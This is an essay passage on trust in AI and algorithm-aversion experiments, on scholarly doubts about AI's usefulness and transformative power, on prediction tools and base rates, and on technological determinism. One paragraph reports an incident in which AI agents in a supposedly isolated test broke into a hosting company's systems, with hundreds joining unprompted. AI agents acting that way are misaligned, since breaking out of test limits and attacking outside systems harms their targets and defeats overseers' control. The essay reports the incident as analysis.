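| Largest adjustment allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model (%) | Average adjustment by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | – |
| 2 | 68 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 71 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 71 | 5.0 |

People found being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles almost as attractive as being able to adjust it by 10, although 2 percentiles is small compared with the average error of 17.5. They wanted some control over the result but seemed to care little about the amount.

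The effect also persisted after people saw forecasting errors. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80 percent in every group chose to keep using the model in some form. People who had been free to adjust it were also more willing to use it without adjustment afterward (30 percent, compared with 12 percent of those who had not), apparently because having had control made some of them more comfortable giving it up.

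Adjustments didn't generally make the forecasts better. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who chose to adjust without limit missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. People picked their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but letting people make small changes seems to do little harm if it persuades them to use a better tool.

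In a related experiment with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46 to 69 percent. It raised the share who chose another person's forecasts nearly as much, from 21 to 41 percent. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), a law review article, lists a desire for agency first among the causes of algorithm aversion, but that desire evidently extends to advice from people.

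The participants may have mostly agreed with the model and just wanted to be able to correct an odd forecast, which would explain why they didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. A less reassuring interpretation is that people will accept a token amount of control. Nurses might be much happier with a hospital's ranking tool if they could move a patient up or down one place in its queue. But they would have only a little causal power and nothing close to effective control, because they still couldn't correct the position of a man whom the tool had put twenty places too low.

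The experiments don't establish which interpretation is right, and the participants had only a few dollars at stake. They do show that feeling in control is a poor measure of being in control. For example, if most nurses said in a survey that they were satisfied with their influence over a tool, we still wouldn't know whether they could change what it does.

### Whether doubt comes from ignorance

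In research published in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025, Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. This suggests that people don't doubt AI merely out of ignorance, and that helping them understand it may not win their trust, as technology companies might hope it would.

That finding doesn't prove that doubters are right. Something else could affect both receptivity and knowledge, and people may be willing to use AI without believing what it says. Daily users' greater trust in AI's accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, since people can use a chatbot every day and not know how it works.

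The older experiments give mixed results on whether knowledge builds trust. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, people who were better with numbers relied somewhat more on the algorithm's advice, which suggests that one kind of knowledge does. But in their experiment with security professionals, people who said they knew what an algorithm is took less advice from both algorithms and humans.

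Ignorance can also make people trust a tool too much at first and too little later. The people who expected the model to get 30 states exactly right didn't know how hard the task was. A company that advertises its assistant as nearly flawless may set its customers up for the same disappointment. Telling people in advance how far off a tool's forecasts tend to be, as Dietvorst and colleagues did in their second paper, at least gives them something to compare a mistake with.

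Ignorance explains only some of the doubt about AI. Some doubters are wrong about how good a tool is, or think they understand human experts better than they do. Others know the tool's weaknesses well, presumably including the many AI experts who worry about inaccurate information from AI.

### Chatbots and older algorithms

Applying these results to language models takes some guesswork, because a chatbot differs from a formula that outputs a percentile in ways that probably affect trust.

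A chatbot's mistakes are often harder to see than those in a forecasting experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true answer right after each forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a rental contract has no true answer to compare with the explanation, and may not discover a mistake until the landlord points it out. If aversion depends on seeing errors, it should develop more slowly with chatbots, even when they make just as many.

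Chatbots also have features that made people more accepting in the experiments. They can write sympathetically about a breakup, which might weaken the belief that machines are bad at dealing with feelings. They can respond to details of users' own cases, so they may seem less likely to neglect what makes each user unique. And users can rewrite a chatbot's draft as much as they like. These features suggest that people would trust chatbots more than formulas, though for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

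A person can edit a drafted email before sending it, but not after an AI agent has sent it. The findings on adjustable forecasts suggest that people would resist such an agent more than an equally skilled chatbot, unless the agent asked for approval before important steps.

### One mistake by a better tool

Suppose a clinician judges 70 percent of cases correctly and a diagnostic tool gets 80 percent right. The clinician uses the tool, sees it make one mistake and goes back to relying on herself. Whether her decision is irrational depends on what she knew beforehand.

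Suppose a person who is right in 70 percent of cases stops using an AI tool after seeing it make one mistake. If she knew that the tool had been right in 800 of 1,000 similar cases, one more mistake should hardly matter, because it lowers the tool's record only from 80 percent to 79.9. Without the tool, she can expect 10 more wrong judgments in every 100 cases. Her rule would also probably eliminate a good tool early, because a tool that is right 80 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases. Her own chance of making a mistake in ten cases is 97 percent.

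But suppose there was no such record, and she thought the tool was equally likely to be right 80 percent of the time or 60 percent. Before the mistake, she would estimate its accuracy at 70 percent, the same as her own. A 60 percent tool makes mistakes twice as often as an 80 percent tool, so after seeing one mistake she should think it twice as likely that she has the worse tool. Her estimate then falls to about 67 percent, so she should rely on herself until she learns more, even though the tool is actually more accurate than she is, which she can't yet know.

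A mistake can also show where a tool is weak. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients are children, and the tool does badly with them while the clinician does equally well with everyone.

| Who judges | Adults judged correctly (of 80) | Children judged correctly (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Tool | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Tool for adults, clinician for children | 70 | 14 | 84 |

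If the mistake involves a child and the clinician checks how the tool does with other children, her distrust can lead her to the best arrangement. Her distrust then matches the tool's errors, so it is limited to the cases where the tool does worse and should fade if a new version does better with children.

Some distrust of an AI tool would stay the same whatever the tool's error record. Sometimes this is a bias, as when a clinician abandons a well-tested tool over one mistake but forgives herself for three. Sometimes people have concerns other than accuracy. A patient may want a person to be answerable for her diagnosis, and a nurse may object to a ranking tool because she expects the hospital to use it to cut staff. Raising the tool's accuracy to 95 percent would not answer the nurse's objection, and might well give her more reason to worry.

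## What scholars doubt about AI

Scholars who call themselves skeptical about AI may mean any of four things. Some think that many AI applications don't do what their sellers claim. Some expect AI to change society far less than its developers predict. Others hold that certain uses of AI are wrong however well the software performs. And some think that warnings of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing.

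Someone can easily hold one of these doubts and reject the rest, although people often confuse them. A philosopher may object to AI judges without thinking that they would make more mistakes than human judges, and an economist who expects AI to add little to growth may have no objection to AI judges.

The doubts also differ in what they imply for the assurance that people stay in charge. A hospital whose ranking tool doesn't work loses nothing by switching it off. If the tool does work, patients may die because it was switched off, and a nurse who still wants it gone will find it much harder to persuade others.

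### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues write that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They complain that critics of AI tend to believe the advertising as readily as customers do. For example, auditors of AI hiring tools mostly check whether the tools select enough applicants from each protected group, and rarely ask whether the tools pick good employees.

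Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some tools are designed for impossible tasks. Software meant to detect criminality from photographs cannot work, because a face doesn't reveal whether someone is a criminal. Other tools have a feasible task but are badly built. Idaho set limits on disabled people's Medicaid assistance with a formula whose developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Some tools break down only in use, as when Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. And some sellers mislead their customers. The startup ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

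These cases show how AI products fail, but not how often, because Raji and colleagues deliberately selected failures. To find out whether a kind of tool works, researchers need to set the task in advance and report the result whatever it is.

### Predicting individual lives

Researchers have done this for tools that predict individuals' futures, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a student will drop out. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and ninth birthday. The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half the families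 while building their models, and the researchers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

The score was R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a model that is always right. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

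Six outcomes is a small number, and the organizers may have happened to pick hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly things like height and weight, which don't require a complicated model. For example, a child's sex and height at nine predict height at 15 nearly as accurately as the best of the thousands of models.

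*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that poor results in Salganik and colleagues' competition don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable, since bigger datasets with more informative variables might allow better predictions. Cantrell and colleagues' work also had limits. They used only half of the survey's families, keeping the rest for a final check, and left out some promising newer methods.

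A Dutch competition partly answers this objection. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had researchers predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams worked with government records on about 6 million people. The best model using these records correctly identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and when it predicted a child, it was right 55 percent of the time. A specially trained language model did slightly worse than the winner, which used an older method based on decision trees. Adding people to the training data beyond about 100,000 hardly improved the predictions.

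The best model using a much smaller survey did better, largely because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children. Sivak and colleagues also estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy, which no model could eliminate, explained only part of the error. Better data could therefore still help, and the most useful data may be what people say about their own plans, which an official deciding their case could ask them about.

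### How an accurate tool can be mostly wrong

Even a tool far better than those models can produce mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose that 100 of a county's 10,000 families will seriously harm a child in the next two years, and the county buys a tool to identify them. The tool has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 percent of the families where harm will occur, and 90 percent specificity, meaning it clears 90 percent of the others.

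The tool flags 90 of the 100 dangerous families and 10 percent of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 990. Of the 1,080 families it flags, only one in 12 is dangerous. The seller can truthfully say that the tool classifies 90 percent of families correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 99 percent correctly.

The proportion of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is. All rows below are for the same tool.

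| Families where harm will occur (of 10,000) | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The same tool can appear to work well in one place and work badly in another. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a similar problem with the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it. The risk thresholds are therefore badly wrong in those places, and courts detain too many people.

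Whether 990 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the county does with the families it flags. If it sends someone to offer help with childcare, it may accept 990 unnecessary visits in order to reach 90 dangerous families. If it takes the children away, the same tool is disastrous, because 990 families wrongly lose their children.

Having a person check each flag would help if that person's mistakes were unrelated to the tool's. A social worker who was also right about 90 percent of families of each kind would confirm 81 of the correct flags and 99 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But a social worker who reads the same misleading file as the tool will probably make many of the same mistakes.

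### The case against predicting people at all

Wang and colleagues, who include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think the problem goes beyond accuracy. They studied eight tools that make predictions about people to help decide how to treat them, and found seven recurring flaws. One is that developers often predict the wrong thing because it is easier to measure. For example, ImpactPro, a tool for choosing who needs extra medical care, predicted patients' medical costs, but patients with poor access to care can have low costs and still be very ill.

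Another flaw is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that sets a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should treat any such tool as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

The best reply is that without these tools, a person usually has to guess the future instead. Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions model made smaller mistakes than the people who distrusted it. Judges and social workers can also pursue the wrong goal or make things worse by intervening. Poor predictions alone therefore don't show that a county should stop using a tool. The county would also need to know how well its staff did without it. Salganik and colleagues recommend making this comparison and also comparing the tool with a simple formula.

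But the reply doesn't justify tools that nobody has compared with anything. It also doesn't account for scale, because one bad tool can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a bad doctor works in one.

### Withdrawing a tool that fails

Companies and their customers do sometimes abandon tools that fail. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic claimed that the program gave a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't between 76 and 83 percent of the time, but a 2021 study found that it did so only 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. After that study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. The cancer center MD Anderson canceled its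 contracts for IBM's Watson after spending $62 million and getting no results.

Officials have kept using other tools after they failed. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition trial despite a reported error rate of 100 percent. In Indiana, a welfare automation program was followed by a 54 percent increase in denied applications, yet the governor stuck with it and its $1.4 billion contract.

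In Indiana, the people who lost their benefits had no power to cancel the contract. The governor could have decided otherwise, as the assurance requires, but that did little to help the applicants. In Idaho, even the officials who reviewed appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results. A class action lawsuit forced the state to reveal how the formula worked.

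People lose little by giving up a tool that doesn't work, but someone still has to find out that it doesn't work and be able to do something about it. Raji and colleagues note that American consumer protection law can already help, because the Federal Trade Commission may act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

### Whether AI will transform society

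A tool that works well may still not change society much. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who think AI will profoundly change society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics." They divide each camp by how confident its members are about predicting the distant future.

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society | AI will probably transform society |
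| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead | Such predictions are possible, but the transformationalists' are wrong |

Only strong transformationalists have to hold that people can't stop AI from transforming society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example, since he calls the merging of human and artificial intelligence humanity's "destiny." A weak transformationalist can believe that AI will probably transform society but that a government could prevent it.

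According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree about three questions.

The first doubt is whether a machine can be intelligent, and whether anyone could tell if one were. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that intelligence depends on something about living brains. If they are right, a computer that behaves intelligently is only imitating intelligence.

The second question is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Kurzweil bases his forecasts on trends he traces back to the Big Bang. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects modest effects from AI, refuses to predict more than ten years ahead.

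The third is whether progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down. Fisher and Severini present this as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are problems in one area that hold up progress in others. Progress accelerates if innovations come faster, because each innovation makes the next one easier, and stalls if bottlenecks multiply faster. Skeptics can cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so the same progress took more and more effort.

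Forecasters who expect exponential growth and those who expect growth to level off have both made bad predictions. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would be shooting up toward infinity by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks that most growth eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and predicted that it would settle at around 72 percent of the population. In the United States it has since passed 90 percent. An S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one until it bends, and it is often impossible to tell from early data where the bend will be.

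Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to be right about all three questions. That is fair for the strong version of their view, which claims certainty, but less fair for the weak version. AI could transform society without progress accelerating forever, just as cars did, and it could take over most office work without being intelligent in Searle's sense.

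Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys of experts can settle the matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on such surveys when he argued that human-level AI was likely by the middle of this century. In one survey, only 31 percent of those invited took part, and people who already take human-level AI seriously are probably more willing to respond.

### What the results of 2026 refute

Fisher and Severini describe the dispute as mostly philosophical, but some skeptical claims are predictions, and a few of those have failed. One was that AI models could only recombine their training data and would be unable to solve new kinds of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the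 best frontier model scored 0.5 percent.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9 percent when the software connecting it to the games used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but either would have surprised someone who thought language models couldn't handle such games. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

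The same happened in mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch had corrected errors in the test and reduced it from 50 problems to 43 between the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the rise.

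A skeptic can still say that Astra gets the answers without reasoning. The linguist Emily Bender argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models model which words tend to follow which, and that the people testing them may mistake this for reasoning. High scores can't refute this claim, because it is about how a model reaches its answers. For the same reason, it is a poor basis for predicting what models will be able to do. Anyone who inferred from it in January that models would keep failing at unfamiliar puzzles was wrong by autumn. A mathematician whose problem has been solved may also not care much whether the process is called reasoning.

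### What they leave standing

Other doubts have held up better. Acemoglu bases his expectations partly on a distinction between easy tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and hard ones such as management, where it isn't. He argues that AI will mostly learn the hard tasks by copying people, and so won't outperform them. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers, so AI's success on them doesn't refute this argument.

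Research questions usually have no known answers to check results against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. The study also came out in July, before Astra's release, so its result may not reflect a lasting limit. It does suggest that scores on problems with known answers can exaggerate how well agents do on problems without known answers.

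Recent research also supports doubts about AI's economic benefits. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. This gap would make sense if deciding what to build and getting people to want it take more effort than writing the code. Still, a 30 percent increase in releases is large by the standards of most new tools, and firms may need years to reorganize around a new technology.

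If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in "AI as Normal Technology," lawmakers and unions will have more time to respond. Disappointment can also slow AI's development. Bender recounts how American and British funders cut back AI research after reports in 1966 and 1973 found much enthusiasm and few results.

Slow change gives people time to control AI, but those who think its progress is inevitable may not use that time. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research*, warn AI researchers against assuming that the public will adopt whatever they build, because that assumption turns the people affected into onlookers. Fisher and Severini add that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so, since companies and states that believe this want to build it first.

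### Uses that would be wrong even if they worked

Raji and colleagues say that if a product works, people can weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some uses of computers were wrong whatever their benefits.

In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. As Bender explains, it followed simple rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and turning a statement into a question. If someone typed "You hate me," it might ask what made the person think so. Weizenbaum chose therapy because therapists of one school can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world. He was disturbed when people confided in the program anyway, and more disturbed when some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy.

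Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that computers ought not to do certain things, even if they can. Computers calculate, he argues, but some decisions call for judgment, which comes from having lived a human life. A judge who sends someone to prison knows what it is to lose a year, and a therapist knows what grief is. A machine might produce the same prison sentence or the same comforting words, but Weizenbaum thought it would still be wrong to give it either role.

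The obvious objection is that refusing to use a machine that works can hurt people. Someone who can't afford a therapist may be better off with a program than with nobody. If an AI system gave fairer sentences than human judges do, insisting on a human judge would keep some defendants in prison longer than they should be.

Weizenbaum's defenders can reply that people want more from a judge than a correct sentence. A defendant may be entitled to have somebody hear him and take responsibility for the decision. This argument seems stronger for courts than for therapy, where the patient can choose for himself and no one else bears the result. It also seems to allow a judge to consult software, as long as the judge really makes the decision.

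Bender makes a related objection to the term "artificial intelligence". She argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start, when researchers in the 1950s needed one name for a varied grant proposal. Today the term covers software that works out the shapes of proteins, software that recommends films and software that supposedly spots criminals by their faces. Using one name for them suggests that a single flexible thing can do all of this. A police chief who has heard that AI solved a famous problem in biology may be more willing to believe a salesman whose product has nothing in common with the biology software.

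Bender is right that a program's success at one job is no evidence about an unrelated program, and replacing "AI" with a description of the particular software would improve many arguments. But she goes too far when she says that the systems called AI are all separate and each built for one purpose. A single frontier model can now translate a letter, write software and solve a research problem in mathematics. Such a model's success at one task is some evidence of how well it will do at others, though the evidence is limited.

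Better performance doesn't weaken Weizenbaum's objection to robot therapists, but it makes the objection harder to act on, because patients might well miss a robot therapist that was good. A society that banned it would have to tell them why, and some would probably use one from abroad. This kind of doubt is therefore a harder test of the assurance than the sepsis program, since people would have to give up something they want.

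### Whether warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated

In May 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the head of the United Nations cited their warning when he proposed new international rules. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, when experts disagreed deeply.

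The year before, Raji and colleagues had argued that people who fear AI will escape human control assume that it works very well, even though many AI products hardly work at all. They called such fears "extremely premature." They also used the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts to condemn them. For example, many people feared that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica could use voters' personalities to manipulate them, but its method was barely better than chance at identifying those personalities.

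Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some executives want regulation because it would protect their companies from new competitors. That may be true of some of them, but their warnings could still be right. An investor in AI also has a financial reason to dislike regulation.

Skeptics can no longer answer worries about control just by saying that AI isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a research group that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI did contain the agents, and the incident doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

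The incident also shows a problem with Raji and colleagues' argument that AI has to work before it can work too well. The agents were dangerous because they were very good at breaking into computers and bad at staying within the limits of the test. Raji and colleagues' own list of failures includes products that lack safety features, so a runaway agent can be seen as an extreme case of the faulty products they were already worried about.

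The complaint that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harm is a separate one, because even a correct warning could draw attention away from other problems. Whether this happens is hard to measure. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an early forerunner of Bengio and colleagues' review, covers both subjects. It has a section on products that don't work and reprints a list of failures that closely matches Raji and colleagues'. Some remedies would also address both kinds of harm. Independent testing before release, for example, could catch a bad sepsis program as well as an agent that ignores its limits. But money and lawmakers' time are limited, and a parliament that spends a year on extinction may well not get to welfare software.

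If the skeptics are right, the ordinary ways of dealing with bad products will mostly be enough. A company sells a tool, someone discovers that it fails, and its customers stop using it. This happened with Epic's program, but only after hospitals had used it for several years. This process works only if people survive the failure and can still switch the system off when they discover it. Those who warn of catastrophe worry about systems that would not meet one or both of these conditions.

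## Whether technology follows a course of its own

A hospital that drops a bad ranking tool may well buy a similar one from another vendor five years later, because the data, the computers and the demand for such tools will all still be there. If that happens every time, hospitals decide which products they use, but those decisions hardly affect how the technology develops.

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops by a logic of its own, shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. It challenges the first two premises of the assurance, that every step is a human decision and that the people who make it could decide otherwise. The opposing view, social constructivism, holds that the form a technology takes results from the choices, interests and disputes of social groups.

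People who argue about determinism often run together three claims:

- **Fixed order.** Inventions come in roughly the same sequence wherever people invent things.
- **Social effects.** Technology largely determines how people live, work and govern themselves.
- **No steering.** Nobody can change where technology is going.

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produced a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. That is a claim about social effects, and someone could accept it and still think that people might have done without steam-mills. Only "no steering" directly contradicts the assurance, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims, just as the fairly fixed order in which children learn to crawl, walk and run doesn't determine where they will go.

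### Ellul, Winner, Heilbroner and Hughes

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave one of the bleakest accounts in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant every method people adopt because it is the most efficient, including office procedures and propaganda as well as machines. He thought that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they will adopt that one, and that calling this a choice is misleading. In Ellul's view, a hospital manager who compares two ranking tools and finds that one saves more lives has nothing left to decide.

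This works only if people agree on what to measure. If one tool saves slightly more lives and the other lets nurses correct it, the manager can't choose between them by measurement alone. Ellul might have answered that hospitals end up caring about whatever they can count, and they often do. But in a foreword to the American edition, he also wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people saw the danger and decided to assert their freedom.

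The American political theorist Langdon Winner explained in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) how technology could seem out of control even when people make every decision. Large technical systems need trained staff, reliable suppliers and steady demand, and the organizations that run them work hard to secure all three. People adjust their goals to suit the means they already have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a hospital might tell nurses to stop describing symptoms in their own words because its ranking tool reads only checkboxes. Someone at the hospital would have made that decision, though probably no one wanted this change when the hospital bought the tool.

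In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended the claim that technology develops in a fixed order. He argued that inventions rarely go far beyond what people already know, and that people must also be able to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in the first century, but people couldn't build a useful steam engine until ironworkers could make large cylinders accurately enough to fit a piston. Heilbroner thought that technology's social effects were strongest in societies that let technology change freely but hadn't yet built institutions to guide it. If he was right, better institutions might give people more control.

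The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a technical system becomes harder to change as money, skills and habits build up around it. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which had learned to make ammonia under high pressure and expanded production enormously during the First World War. After the war, it needed new uses for its engineers and equipment, so it turned to other high-pressure processes, including one that made gasoline from coal. That gasoline cost much more than gasoline from oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had by then joined, agreed to supply it to the Nazi government. Years of investment had made it much easier to continue on this path than to leave it, although the chemistry didn't force anyone to do so.

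Ellul's pessimism rests on the idea that the most efficient method always wins, so early choices hardly matter. The idea that systems gain momentum gives a different reason for pessimism, because it implies that early choices matter a great deal and that people lose control because they made those choices carelessly or long ago. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, leans toward the efficiency explanation. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that scholars probably overstate how often early choices lock in a technology. He thinks costs and benefits usually decide which technology wins, whatever people choose at the start, though some people say that electric cars, for instance, could have won a century ago with more investment.

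### An argument from a company that sells automation

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make an unusually strong case for determinism about AI. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Their argument about the order of invention goes roughly like this:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses.
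2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do.
3. Societies that had no contact with each other arrived at the same basic technologies.
4. So there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.
5. So the "tech tree" is "discovered, not forged," and humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

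A tech tree is a diagram that shows which inventions make which others possible. The term comes from strategy games, in which players unlock gunpowder or railroads by researching something else first.

Barnett and colleagues then apply this to a choice that many people think AI companies have, between building tools that assist workers and building agents that replace them. In their example, someone cleaning with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that companies will build machines that replace workers because these don't need a person present, and that the only real choice is whether to help build them sooner or wait for others to do it. They also think that building these machines would be good, because it would bring medical cures and great wealth.

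The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that Mechanize needs talented engineers to believe the outcome is inevitable, and that people who really believed it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. It is reasonable to suspect Mechanize's motives, but recruiting doesn't show that it doubts its own claim. Someone who is certain that a city will get a railroad can still want to build it first, or ten years sooner. Drago also co-founded an AI company, and he urges engineers to build AI that keeps people in work. Since both sides benefit from being believed, it makes more sense to check the argument than to question motives.

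### Inventions that several people make at once

The best support for the argument is multiple discovery, in which different people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and running an electric current through it. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a nearly identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, believed that multiple discovery was normal and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

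These cases show that inventors are rarely indispensable. If Hall had never worked on aluminum, the world would still have had cheap aluminum by about the same date. But Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry, and both benefited from new generators that had made electricity cheaper. Bell and Gray were both trying to improve the telegraph in the same country. Multiple discovery is therefore evidence of what inventors tend to do when they have the same knowledge and similar customers, and much weaker evidence of what would happen in a society without that knowledge or those customers.

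It also doesn't show that everything within reach gets invented. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with an imaginary tree that holds 1,000 apples. A thousand blindfolded men each reach up and grab one apple at random. On average, this is what happens:

| Men who grab the same apple | Apples (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
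| Two | 184 |
| Three or more | 80 |

At least two men grab each of 264 apples, about 42 percent of the 632 that anyone touches. A historian who studied only those 632 would find many duplicates and might conclude that every ripe apple gets picked, when more than a third stay on the tree. Unlike the blindfolded men, real inventors crowd around whatever looks promising, which produces more duplicates and may leave other ideas unexplored.

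If another 1,000 men came every year and the apples stayed put, only about seven would be left untouched after five years. So the determinist can reply, with good reason, that somebody will eventually invent anything useful as long as people keep looking.

However, "eventually" can be a very long time. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to put all major inventions on one timeline. The Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest known evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans invented the mechanical clock. Older hourglasses may have broken without leaving a trace, but if there were none, people went some 1,300 years without making one even though they had what they needed.

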